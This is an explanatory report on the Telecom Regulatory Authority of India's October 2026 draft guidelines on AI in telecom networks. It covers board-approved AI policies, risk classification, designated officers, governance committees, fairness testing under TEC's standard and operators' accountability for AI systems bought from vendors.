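# Board-approved AI policies, risk classification and human oversight in the Indian telecom regulator's draft AI guidelines

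## The draft, the companies it covers and the policy behind it

Parliament created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997. TRAI regulates telecom tariffs and quality of service, and it advises the central government, which licenses telecom companies. On 30 October 2026 it published draft guidelines on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in telecom networks and services. The draft would have telecom companies adopt a board-approved AI policy, classify their AI systems as high, medium or low risk, and ensure that people can supervise and correct those systems.

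### Who would have to comply, and with what

According to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), the draft covers licensed telecom service providers and entities authorised to establish, operate, maintain or expand a network, both called operators here. It applies to them only if they use AI, or plan to, in their networks or services, so it presumably would not cover software that a phone company uses to screen job applicants.

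The first group includes the phone companies Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL. The second seems to include companies that run network infrastructure but don't sell phone plans. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* reports that the draft applies to licences whether they were issued under the Telegraph Act of 1885 or the Telecommunications Act of 2023, which is replacing it.

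Nokia and Ericsson are building AI into the network equipment they sell, according to Free Press Journal, but selling equipment does not make a company an operator. The draft would affect such suppliers indirectly, because an operator would be responsible for what its AI systems do, whether it built them, bought them from a vendor or did some of each.

The draft would require each operator to write an AI policy, have its board or an equivalent governing body approve it, and review it at least once each financial year. EconoTimes reports that the policy would place every AI system in a high, medium or low risk tier based on its importance to the network, the financial and operational stakes, and its possible effects on consumers. A designated officer would have to approve each system before anyone used it, and the operator would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before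 deploying or modifying it. Employees would monitor the system in use and step in when it made a wrong decision. An AI Governance and Safety Committee under a senior executive would supervise all of this. The operator would record and investigate any incident, and report it to TRAI if its severity was critical or high.

The draft is not yet binding. TRAI accepted written comments until 27 November 2026. EconoTimes reports that TRAI set no date for a final decision and did not estimate the cost of compliance. By early December, neither an extension nor a final version had been reported. Even with a final version, it would be unclear how much legal force such guidelines carry.

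### Where operators use AI

Much of the AI in a telecom network is used to predict what will happen next or to sort things into types, such as ordinary and suspicious calls, rather than to run chatbots. The software does this using patterns it has learned from past data.

Telecom operators can use AI to manage network traffic. Each small area of a mobile network has a base station that can carry only so much data at once. If thousands of people gather for a cricket match, the base station there reaches its limit and everyone's connection slows. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) describes how AI can predict such a jump in demand and help the operator allocate extra capacity in advance. The same kind of system can also find existing congestion and move resources towards it.

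Operators can predict equipment faults in a similar way. A radio unit or power supply often shows warning signs before it fails, such as running hot or producing more errors. A model trained on many earlier failures can detect these signs, so an engineer can replace the part before customers notice anything. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan K, 2026) lists three places where operators can use such tools: the radio access network (the antennas and base stations that phones connect to), the transport network (the links between sites) and the core (the central systems that recognise subscribers and route their traffic). AI can also cut electricity use, for example by putting radio equipment to sleep when few people are using it.

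Fraud and spam detection affects customers more directly. The system looks for patterns that ordinary callers rarely produce, such as a number that calls thousands of strangers a day and almost never receives a call. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in February 2026 that AI was blocking hundreds of millions of spam calls daily in India, according to Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* (2026), a summary of a session at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting the government hosted that month. At this volume, even small error rates matter. A hypothetical filter that blocked 200 million calls a day and was wrong about one in a thousand of them would stop 200,000 legitimate calls every day.

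Chatbots answer routine customer service questions. A chatbot's error will usually annoy one customer, whereas an error in traffic management could cut off service to a district.

It is clearer what AI can do for an operator than which AI systems each Indian operator already uses. Baburajan K discusses the four large companies by name, but mostly describes what AI "can support" or what they "could benefit from". Free Press Journal reports that Jio and Airtel already use AI for customer identification and fraud prevention, and Lahoti's spam figure also concerns systems in service. The public accounts are less clear about how far Indian networks already depend on AI for traffic management and fault prediction, and less clear still about how often the software acts without human approval.

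Whether a system recommends a change to an engineer or makes the change itself matters a good deal for the draft. An engineer who receives a recommendation decides by default whether to change the network, but when the system makes the change, someone has to design a role for a person. The industry is moving towards systems that make changes themselves. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that Lahoti described a shift from conventional automation to networks with much more autonomy when he spoke to the Cellular Operators Association of India, an industry body, on 14 September 2026. Nokia and the chipmaker NVIDIA have introduced a platform on which operators can build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, across their network operations.

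### From a broad proposal in 2023 to a sector draft in 2026

TRAI's work on AI began well before October. The National Digital Communications Policy of 2018 had named AI among the technologies that India should harness, and on 6 June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications, which licenses operators, wrote to TRAI about a roadmap for AI in the communications sector. TRAI (2023) traces its work on the subject to that letter. TRAI published its consultation paper, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), on 5 August 2022. Comments were due by 16 September and counter-comments, in which parties could answer one another, by 30 September. TRAI issued its recommendations on 20 July 2023, more than four years after the letter.

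TRAI recommended a framework for AI across the whole economy, not just telecom. Its rules would grow stricter as the possible harm grew, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. TRAI wanted a new independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to run the framework. According to the news item *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*, this authority would have overseen the development of responsible AI and regulated AI uses throughout the country.

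TRAI can only make recommendations on such matters, and the government did not take up the plan as TRAI had written it. When asked about the plan at an industry event, Lahoti said that the recommendations were with the government, implying that it had not yet made a decision. He also said that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had begun projects with research bodies and universities on how to test whether AI is trustworthy (Lokmat Times, *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*).

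Meanwhile, MeitY's senior advisers formed a smaller panel in 2023 to work out how India should govern AI. The ministry opened the panel's draft to public comment early in 2025 and received over 2,500 responses, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a client note from the law firm Khaitan & Co. A second committee then reviewed the responses and settled the final text, a ministry official said in Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. The resulting India AI Governance Guidelines cover every sector, and TRAI's draft now applies them to telecom.

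MeitY issued these guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to Khaitan & Co, and copies were circulating that month. Operators had therefore had the parent document for almost a year when TRAI published its draft. Official statements disagree about the date, however. *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), an IANS news report on the Ministry of Communications' statement about the draft, dates the parent guidelines' release to February 2026. That date probably refers to a second, more ceremonial launch. A government paper published by the Press Information Bureau (PIB) on 15 February 2026 describes the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", the same summit at which Lahoti spoke about spam calls.

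The guidelines rest on seven principles, which the government calls sutras:

- trust as the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Several of these principles are the basis for duties in the draft. For accountability, the draft requires a designated officer and makes operators answerable for AI they have bought. For "People first", it requires human oversight. But under "Innovation over restraint", regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal, and requiring approval before every use of every AI system is a form of caution. Operators who think the draft too heavy could cite this principle from its parent document.

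The institutions PIB lists are an AI Governance Group, a Technology & Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute, but not the national authority TRAI proposed in 2023. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give the Safety Institute the work of research, draft standards and safety testing, which makes it a technical adviser without a regulator's powers over companies. TRAI's 2023 idea of regulating AI by degree of risk returns in the 2026 draft, but the draft covers only one sector and would leave risk classification to the operators, whereas TRAI had earlier wanted it done under the national authority.

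During 2026 TRAI's public statements came steadily closer to the content of the draft. On 21 January it held an event on AI in telecommunication with the Software Technology Parks of India, a government body that promotes the software industry. TRAI (2026) presented the event largely as a showcase for use cases, though the programme also covered policy and implementation problems. Lahoti's remarks there were more guarded. BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns* reports that he raised concerns about how AI-based systems work and how they might affect millions of users. In his September speech he said operators should assess risks, keep logs of what their systems decide, test models before deployment and retain human oversight of high-impact systems. Most of these measures appeared in the draft six weeks later.

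### TRAI's reasons for acting

The official case for the guidelines starts with how much else depends on telecom. The ministry's statement, as reported by IANS, mentions public and essential online services, trade, national security, emergency response and critical information infrastructure. India also had 1.114 billion internet subscribers in June 2026, by TRAI's count. A fault in software that helps run these networks can therefore do harm far beyond the company that installed it.

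TRAI points to three ways AI could weaken a network, which EconoTimes lists as biased results, shifts in model behaviour and deliberate attacks. A biased system's errors affect some people more than others. For instance, a fraud detector trained mostly on records from one region might keep flagging ordinary customers in another because their calling habits differ from those in the records.

Shifts in behaviour are harder to notice. A model that forecasts traffic has learned from the past, so if people's habits change, perhaps because a new video service takes off, its forecasts get worse even though nobody has changed the software. This could happen even if the operator tested the model carefully at the start, which is a good reason to ask for monitoring after deployment as well as approval before it.

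AI systems also face attackers who adapt. Someone who works out how a spam filter detects spam calls can change their calls to avoid detection, and someone who can feed false readings into a traffic system may be able to make it send capacity to the wrong place.

These arguments are about what could happen. Neither EconoTimes nor Free Press Journal mentions an AI failure in an Indian network that prompted TRAI to act, and the draft seems meant more to prevent a problem than to respond to one. The worry is still reasonable, since operators are handing more decisions to software. TRAI is most concerned about critical components, where a wrong automated decision could take down services for everyone who depends on them.

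## What it means for a board to approve an AI policy

Operators would carry out most of the draft's other duties under their AI policy, so the effect of those duties depends largely on what the policy says and how seriously the board takes it. Company law already makes directors responsible for overseeing risk, and the draft would add a specific document that they must approve.

### What the policy would contain

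According to Free Press Journal, the policy would have to cover risk assessment, deployment approvals, data governance, human oversight and consumer grievances. For a spam filter, the operator would have to decide how to judge the harm the filter could do, who can approve its launch and which call records it may learn from. The operator would also have to set out in the policy when staff can step in and what customers can do if the filter blocks their numbers by mistake. EconoTimes adds that data handling would have to be secure and lawful, and that a central database, separate from the one for AI incidents, would record reports of AI-related harm to users and how they were resolved.

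A policy could cover all five of these subjects and still commit the operator to very little. For example, one policy might promise "appropriate human oversight of network automation", while another forbids any AI system from switching off more than ten base stations at once without an engineer's consent. Only the second gives staff a rule they can apply and an investigator something to check afterwards. The published accounts of the draft don't mention a minimum level of detail.

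The yearly review requirement allows almost two years between reviews. India's financial year runs from April to March, so an operator could review its policy in April 2028 and again in March 2030 and still have done so once in each financial year. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring new assessments whenever an operator modifies a system, but those assessments test the system against the policy and may not show that the policy itself is out of date.

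It is also unclear who must do the review. EconoTimes reports that operators would review the policy, which leaves open whether the board must approve it again or managers can confirm that no changes are needed. Kumar reports a different yearly duty: the AI Governance and Safety Committee would review the operator's AI systems at least once every financial year. The draft may well include both duties. They would work best together if the committee gave its findings to the board before the board reviewed the policy again.

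### What the board would decide

Approving a policy, approving an AI system and supervising a system in use are separate tasks. Suppose an operator wants to buy software that reroutes traffic without an engineer's approval. The board would already have approved a policy, which might require such software to run for three months in an advisory role before it can act alone. A designated officer would then decide whether this product had met that requirement. Once the software was in use, employees would monitor it and the committee would supervise.

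The board reportedly approves only the policy and the setting up of the committee, which Kumar says needs approval from the board or an equivalent body. The board might therefore never hear of the traffic software. That seems reasonable for a company with many AI systems, since directors who meet a few times a year can't examine each one. But the board's influence on any system then depends on how much the policy settles in advance, and a vague policy leaves the real decisions to the designated officer.

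Baburajan K expects the proposals to make responsible AI a matter for the whole enterprise, not only for the network engineering and IT departments. He also suggests that operators might start keeping inventories of their AI applications. An inventory would be useful to a board because directors can't tell whether a policy covers the company's AI if nobody has listed it.

A company whose board has approved its AI policy would still answer to TRAI when something goes wrong, according to both Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) and Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi version of a Press Trust of India report. The quality of the policy would not change this. Approval might change the position of the directors themselves, but that depends mostly on company law.

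### What directors take on when they approve it

Under section 166 of the Companies Act 2013, directors must act in good faith and in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community. They must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and exercise independent judgment. These duties apply to decisions about AI, so an operator's directors must take reasonable care over AI that could bring down the network, whether or not the draft is adopted.

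Approval would make it harder for directors to show that they knew nothing. Under Section 149 of the Act, independent directors and most other non-executive directors are liable for the company's wrongdoing only if it happened with their knowledge, "attributable through Board processes", and with their consent or connivance, or if they had not acted diligently. A director who has never seen a board paper about AI can plausibly say that the matter never reached the board. That is harder to say after voting for a policy, because the company must keep minutes of board meetings that name any director who dissented from a resolution.

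A vote for a policy shows that a director knew the company used AI and had rules for it, but not that the director knew a particular traffic system was faulty. If employees broke the policy, the directors could cite it in their defence. Approval would probably matter most where the board had been told of a problem, for instance in a yearly review, and did nothing.

The Act also requires the board to describe the company's risk management policy in its annual report to shareholders and to identify any risks that it believes could threaten the company's existence. Directors must also state that they have set up proper systems to ensure compliance with all applicable laws and that these systems work effectively. This statement would presumably cover TRAI's guidelines if they became binding. If they remained advisory, directors could reasonably argue that they were not "applicable laws", which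 would remove one of the stronger links between the AI policy and the directors' own duties.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator, requires the 1,000 largest listed companies by market value to have a risk management committee. Most of the committee's members must be directors, at least one of them independent, and its work must specifically cover cyber security. The rule applies to Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea. Their boards could ask their committees to examine a draft AI policy before the full board votes on it, which would give a few directors time to review it properly.

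Reliance Jio is a little different because its licensed company, Reliance Jio Infocomm, is a subsidiary of the Reliance group. The draft's duties fall on the operator, so it seems the subsidiary's board must approve the policy. The parent company's directors may have more power over spending, but a policy written for the whole group, which also sells groceries and refines oil, would not suit a mobile network well.

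### Operators without an ordinary board

The draft would let an "equivalent governing body" approve the policy instead of a board. BSNL is owned by the government, but it is a company with its own board of directors and would not need this exception. Its board does, however, have less control over money than a private operator's board. BSNL has relied on several government rescue packages, and a policy that called for expensive testing or extra staff could depend on funds that the directors can't grant. The Department of Telecommunications, which is responsible for BSNL, also licenses its competitors.

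A small internet provider has the opposite problem. It is usually a private limited company, which by law needs only two directors, and these may be the founders who also run the network. They could easily approve a policy, but board approval is meant to ensure that somebody other than the managers reviews it, and in that case the board and the managers are the same people. One of the founders might also be the designated officer and lead the committee. Unless TRAI adjusts the duties to the size of the company, such a provider could meet every formal requirement without anybody other than its founders reviewing the policy.

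The exception therefore matters mainly for operators that are not companies, such as partnerships, where the partners would presumably be the equivalent body. A large operator might also be tempted to use it by having a committee of executives approve the policy and calling that committee equivalent. TRAI could prevent this by allowing the exception only where an operator has no board.

Telecom licences already contain rules about boards. JSA's *Telecommunications Newsletter Oct Dec 2025* (2026), from an Indian law firm, describes a licence condition that most of a licensee's directors must be Indian citizens. Another condition requires a foreign chairman, managing director, chief executive or chief financial officer to go through security vetting every year. The Department of Telecommunications found lapses in compliance with these and related conditions, and told all internet service providers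 to follow them strictly or risk losing their licences. If some providers neglected these conditions, a requirement for board approval of an AI policy will also need enforcement, and checking whether a director has thought about the policy is much harder than checking the director's citizenship.

### The Reserve Bank's version of the same idea

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, considered board-approved AI policies before TRAI did. It set up a committee led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, to propose a framework for AI in finance. The committee's August 2025 report, FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence), made 26 recommendations, including that banks and other institutions regulated by the RBI should have an AI policy approved by their boards.

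Both policies would cover governance, operational safeguards and consumer protection. The FREE-AI version would also cover auditing and liability, and would have the board set the institution's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept in return for the benefits. Risk appetite is arguably the part that most needs a board, but it is missing from the reported contents of TRAI's policy.

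The FREE-AI committee also gave more thought to institutions that would struggle to comply. It suggested that industry bodies give smaller institutions a template for the policy and recommended training in AI governance for directors and senior executives. A template would save a small internet provider a lot of legal work, but dozens of providers might adopt the same text without checking whether it suits their networks.

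The committee's report did not bind any bank, since its recommendations become duties only if the RBI puts them into its own directions. Its clearest influence so far has been outside finance. MeitY took the seven sutras of the India AI Governance Guidelines, the parent document of TRAI's draft, from FREE-AI. The idea of board approval may also have reached TRAI from FREE-AI through those guidelines, though the RBI had for years been asking banks for board-approved policies on many other subjects.

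That history makes the comparison less favourable to TRAI. RBI supervisors regularly inspect banks and can ask for the policy and evidence that staff follow it. Since April 2024 the RBI has also required most banks and larger finance companies to have a board-level IT strategy committee, chaired by an independent director with substantial IT expertise. TRAI's draft, as reported, would require a senior executive to lead the AI committee but would not require any director to understand AI.

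### Would approval lead to better decisions?

One reason to involve the board is that it controls money and priorities. Baburajan K expects that operators might have to invest in risk management, internal auditing, cyber security and training if TRAI adopts the proposals. Network engineers can request these things but usually don't control the budget for them.

Some of the choices are also not really technical. The hypothetical spam filter wrongly blocks 200,000 calls a day. Engineers might be able to reduce that to 40,000 by making the filter more cautious, but it would then let more spam through. They can work out the trade-off between the two kinds of error. How many wrongly blocked calls the company should accept is a question about what it owes its customers, and it makes sense for a board to decide that.

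A board may control budgets only in broad terms, so it could approve a demanding policy without providing the money to carry it out. No safeguard against this appears in the published accounts of the draft. An operator could address the problem quite easily by having managers present the policy's cost along with its text.

Supporters of board approval would argue that it makes directors answerable for the policy, and that people take more care over things they expect to answer for. Company law gives this some support. But approval could become a formality if directors hear only a brief summary from a manager and vote for the policy because the regulator requires them to. Lahoti, TRAI's chairman, said in his September speech that automation should improve outcomes without obscuring accountability, The Pioneer reported. Approving a policy that no director has read could also obscure accountability.

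Experience with cyber security suggests that boards don't necessarily become more involved as a risk becomes better known. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38% in 2021. Many of these businesses were small, so the figures may have little relevance to a company like Airtel. Still, cyber attacks were well known during those years, and general awareness did not keep the subject on boards' agendas. This is an argument for a formal duty, since a yearly review would at least make the company discuss AI regularly, although the discussion might still be poor.

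The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that boards will ask better questions about AI if they are answerable for it. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025), a survey of nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, found that 66% thought their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. Both figures had improved since Deloitte's previous survey, but they are self-assessments, and people may misjudge how much they don't know. In India, the surveys behind the FREE-AI report found that only about a third of respondents, mostly larger banks, had any board-level framework for overseeing AI. Telecom boards are probably not much further ahead, since banks have faced closer supervision of their technology than telecom companies have.

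Some evidence links board expertise to better results. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported in 2025 that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity about 11 percentage points higher than their peers. But successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. Return on equity is also a measure of profit, which a telecom operator could raise by cutting the staff who watch over its network software.

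Directors can ask many useful questions without knowing how a model works, which is the best reply to the objection about expertise. In the same speech, Lahoti asked whether an incorrect automated decision can be quickly overridden and whether services can continue when a function that depends on AI becomes unavailable. Any director could ask managers when they last tested each of these and what happened.

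Judging the answers is harder, so a board needs at least one person, either a director or an independent adviser, who can tell a good test from a bad one. Suppose managers report a successful test in which engineers switched off the traffic software and the network kept running. Directors without experience of networks may well accept the result, but a director with that experience might ask what time of day the test took place. A test at three in the morning, when few people are using their phones, shows very little about what would happen on a busy evening.

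Board approval therefore seems most likely to help at a large listed operator, where directors are separate from the managers and a risk committee can study the policy first. It would help least at a small provider run by its own directors. TRAI could strengthen the duty by requiring some relevant expertise, as the RBI does for IT, and by having the board see the year's AI incidents and complaints whenever it reviews the policy. There may still be time to propose such changes, because on 5 December 2026 TRAI listed the draft as open, with an extension letter attached, although the original deadline for comments had passed.

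## Who approves, supervises and answers for each AI system

Below the board, the designated officer and the AI Governance and Safety Committee would deal with individual AI systems. Both need good test results to do this well, but when the operator has bought the system, the vendor holds much of the information needed to test it.

### The designated officer

The officer would have to approve every AI system before use, from a simple chatbot to software in the core network. Naming one person makes it clearer who is responsible. Otherwise, the network and security teams might each assume that the other had checked a product.

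The press reports don't specify how senior the officer must be, what the officer must know about AI, or whether the officer can come from the department that wants the system. The last gap is probably the most important, because a head of network operations who has promised the board savings from automation is a poor judge of whether the automation is ready. Many banks assign model checks to staff who did not build the model, and TRAI could ask operators to do the same.

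The officer's workload could also be a problem if every change to a system needs approval. A large operator that changed each of its 200 AI systems once a month would make 2,400 changes a year, or nearly ten every working day, and the officer would have to delegate most of the approvals or sign without reading. EconoTimes reports that operators must carry out assessments before deploying or modifying a system, but mentions the officer's approval only before a system is used. If that one approval is enough, a system could change a great deal over several years without being approved again. It would be more sensible for the officer to approve high-risk systems and major changes personally and leave the rest to deputies, provided the final text allows deputies.

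### The committee

The committee would review how AI systems perform, identify risks and ensure that staff correct any problems, according to Kumar. If a fraud detector started rejecting an unusual number of new customers in one state, for example, the committee could have engineers find out why and retrain the model.

A committee can also notice problems that nobody would find by examining one system at a time. For example, an operator might use one AI system to switch off radio equipment at quiet times and another to move phones away from crowded base stations. Each could pass its own tests, yet the second might keep sending phones to equipment that the first is about to switch off.

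The committee's powers are unclear. Its duty to ensure corrective action suggests that it can give orders, but the reports don't mention a power to suspend a system or overrule the designated officer. On membership, they specify only that a senior executive must lead the committee. A designated officer who sat on it would help review systems he or she had approved.

The reports don't specify whether the yearly review covers the policy, the systems or both, so an operator would be safest reviewing both. But a yearly review is too slow as the main check on a system, because a traffic forecast can become unreliable within weeks. The committee would need regular figures between reviews. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecom, has published voluntary guidance on collecting them. According to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in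 telecom networks*, the guidance describes how operators can detect changes in data patterns, track the accuracy of predictions and find anomalies.

### What the operator would check before deployment

The draft calls for validation, conformity and impact assessments. The press accounts don't define them, though Kumar writes that operators would check whether a system works correctly, produces fair results and functions reliably. The definitions below are the usual ones.

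Validation tests whether a system does its job under the conditions it will face. To validate a model that predicts equipment faults, engineers could run it on last year's records. It might give 400 warnings and catch 80 of the 100 real failures, which means 320 warnings were false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on how the cost of sending an engineer to a site compares with the cost of missing a failure.

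Laboratory results are not enough for this. In *AI-Native 6G RAN in Practice*, Thakur and Hasnie point out that users move, traffic varies and real hardware has imperfections that a clean simulation may leave out. A decision at one point in the network can also change conditions elsewhere. They discuss a trial that the Japanese operator SoftBank and the equipment maker Ericsson reported in August 2026. The companies ran an AI scheduler, which adapts transmissions to the quality of each phone's connection, on SoftBank's commercial 5G network and measured download speeds, spectrum efficiency, robustness and stability. A live trial is better evidence than a simulation, but this one covered a single network and the results came from the vendor's side. An Indian operator considering buying similar software would still need to test it on its own network.

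Conformity assessment checks whether a system meets stated requirements, such as a technical standard or the operator's own AI policy. The result is only as useful as those requirements, because a weak standard is easy to meet. The reports don't specify which requirements TRAI has in mind.

An impact assessment examines who a system could harm and how badly, even if it works as designed. Energy-saving software might correctly predict that few people in a village will use their phones after midnight and switch off some of the equipment there. The software would pass validation, but someone who needed an ambulance during those hours might not get a signal.

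### How a fairness test is run and scored

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical body of the Department of Telecommunications, has published a standard for testing whether AI systems are fair. None of the press accounts of TRAI's draft mentions this standard, so operators can't assume that passing TEC's test would satisfy TRAI. The standard is still an example of how an assessment duty could be made more precise.

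*Nishpaksh* (2026), a paper on software built to carry out the test, describes three steps. The tester fills in a standard questionnaire to classify the risk of bias, chooses fairness metrics and the thresholds the system must meet, then runs the system and calculates its scores. According to the paper, caste, region and economic background in India can act as proxies for bias without anyone intending it. A phone company knows where its customers live, though it may have no record of their caste or income.

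*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) explains that unfairness in networks could mean unequal access or skewed routing of traffic, depending on a person's location or type of phone. For example, a traffic-steering model decides which nearby base station should serve each phone. Suppose engineers examine 1,000 phones on overloaded base stations in a city and 1,000 on overloaded base stations in villages. They find that the model moves 800 of the city phones to a less busy base station, but only 600 of the village phones.

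Statistical parity, a common metric, compares how often each group gets the benefit. The gap here is 20 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio, another common metric, divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 60/80, or 0.75. If the tester had set a threshold of 0.8, a rule of thumb from American employment law, the model would fail.

But villages have fewer base stations, so many of the phones there have no better station to move to. A third metric, equal opportunity, compares only the phones that a move would have helped. If the city had 850 of these and the villages had 640, including all the phones that the model moved, then it moved about 94% of them in both places and would pass. The model treats the villages fairly given the equipment they have, although people there still get worse service. The choice of metrics in the second step can therefore decide whether a model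 passes, and an operator should be wary of leaving that choice to the vendor.

The last step produces two combined measures, both proposed in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022). The Bias Index lets a tester compare how biased a system is on different attributes, such as region and sex, while the Fairness Score combines several metrics into one number for the whole system. A single number makes it easier to compare products from different vendors, but a good overall score can hide a bad result on one attribute, so a designated officer should also ask for the results for each attribute.

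Agarwal and colleagues wanted an independent auditor to carry out the test and issue a certificate. TRAI's draft, as reported, leaves assessment to the operator, which is cheaper but means that the assessor already wants to use the system.

The software for the test is called Nishpaksh, Hindi for "impartial". According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), researchers were developing it with TEC, using government funding, partly because existing open-source tools lacked the two combined measures. IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, says that it currently supports only supervised learning models that use tabular data, meaning models that learn from labelled examples arranged in rows and columns. It could therefore test a fraud detector trained on call records that staff have marked as honest or fraudulent, but not a traffic-steering model that learns by trial and error. Engineers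 would have to calculate that model's metrics some other way. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* argues that the standard itself also needs to cover more types of data and models.

TEC's work on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with faults and attacks, is less advanced, and TEC does not seem to have published a finished standard or scoring method. Suraksha (2024), in *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development*, reported that TEC had proposed voluntary standards for rating the robustness of telecom AI. One measure under discussion was how long a system takes to recover from an outage, and companies might have been allowed to certify themselves, according to the news aggregator Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*. An operator could measure recovery time by cutting off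 a traffic model's data at a busy hour, restoring it and timing how long the model takes to work properly again.

The government can give TEC's standards more legal weight. On 17 April 2026, the Government of India (2026) used the Telecommunications Act and its 2025 rules on standards and conformity assessment to notify TEC's standard for recording AI incidents in telecom. The notice does not include TEC's fairness standard. If the government also notified that standard and TRAI referred to it in the final guidelines, "conformity assessment" would have a definite meaning for at least the fairness of an AI system.

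### Why the operator answers for a vendor's AI

There are good reasons to hold operators responsible for AI they have bought. A customer who loses service has a contract with the operator and usually doesn't know who wrote its software. TRAI regulates operators, and would find it much harder to pursue a software company abroad. The operator also decides where to use a system and how much autonomy to give it. This matters because the same traffic model can be fairly harmless when it only makes recommendations to engineers but dangerous when it controls a whole city's network.

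The rule also stops operators from avoiding responsibility by buying all their AI instead of building it. When an operator retrains a vendor's model on its own call records, each company could blame the other's part. Under the draft, TRAI could hold someone responsible without first settling that dispute.

However, an operator can't always control the AI systems it answers for. When its own engineers build a model, they know which data they used and when they changed the model. A vendor may refuse to disclose its training data because the data is a trade secret or belongs to other customers. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can also replace it without the operator noticing. Baburajan K notes that the four large Indian operators work with multiple equipment suppliers, software developers, cloud providers and AI companies, so an operator could face this problem with several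 vendors.

Shared vendors create a risk that no single operator can assess. In his September speech, TRAI's chairman warned against creating new single points of failure, The Pioneer reported. If Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea all bought the same model, one bad update could disrupt all three networks at once, even if each operator had tested it carefully. Only TRAI or the government could identify this risk in advance, and they would need to know which operators used which products.

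National policy does not yet settle how operators and vendors should share responsibility. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for trust across the AI value chain, which includes developers. But they leave the division of liability to future changes in the Information Technology Act, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*. For now, an operator that wants a vendor's help, or compensation when something goes wrong, must get it through the contract.

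### What the contract should say

A purchase contract could close much of the gap with terms such as these:

- **Updates:** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, says what has changed, and installs nothing until the operator agrees.
- **Testing:** The operator gets a copy of each new version to test on its own data.
- **Training data:** The vendor describes where the data came from, what period and types of network it covers, and what is missing. It needn't hand over the data itself.
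- **Reversal:** The vendor keeps the previous version available so that the operator can return to it within minutes.
- **Investigation:** The vendor keeps logs of the model's decisions, gives them to the operator on request, and provides engineers during an incident. The operator can show the logs to TRAI.
- **Security:** The product meets a named standard. One candidate is EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, which covers threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reports that several national standards organisations have approved it.
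- **Subcontractors:** The vendor obtains the same promises from any company whose model or cloud service it relies on.
- **Compensation:** The vendor pays an agreed share of the losses that its faults cause.

The update term would probably cause the most argument. Vendors prefer to keep all their customers on one version, because supporting several is expensive. They also sometimes need to fix a security hole immediately, and waiting 30 days would leave the network exposed. The contract could allow urgent fixes with less notice, but the draft reportedly requires assessments before any modification, and the press accounts mention no exception for emergencies. TRAI should probably add an exception that requires a full assessment soon after the fix.

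Jio, with hundreds of millions of customers, has the bargaining power to insist on most of these terms. A small internet provider will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract or go without the product, yet it would be accountable to TRAI in the same way. An industry body could help by drafting model terms for all its members. Even the best compensation clause would only recover money from the vendor, and TRAI would still hold the operator responsible.

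### One purchase from start to finish

For example, an operator might want to buy a traffic-steering model for a city with 400 base stations. The vendor says the model reduced slow connections by 15% on a network in another country. Since a mistake could disrupt service in a whole area, the operator places the model in the high-risk tier.

To validate the model, engineers first spend six weeks comparing its recommendations, which nobody acts on, with what the existing software does. The model does well on ordinary days, but during a festival it recommends moving so many phones to one neighbouring base station that the move would have overloaded that station too. The vendor explains that the training data included few crowds of that size, and retrains the model with the operator's records. The model is now a mixed system, and the engineers have to validate it again.

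For the conformity assessment, the operator checks the model against its AI policy and the security standard in the contract. From the reported rules, the operator can only guess whether TRAI would consider these the right requirements. For the impact assessment, the operator considers who would suffer if the model failed at eight in the evening. As a result, it keeps the old software ready and bars the model from moving any phone that is making an emergency call.

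The designated officer approves version 3.1 for this city only, and the operator's policy requires the model to advise engineers for three months before it acts alone. After that, the operator lets the model make changes itself. The code is the same, but the possible harm is considerably greater. The reported rules don't specify whether this counts as a modification, or whether extending the model to a second city with hills and fewer base stations does. The cautious course would be to repeat the assessments and ask the officer for a new approval in both cases.

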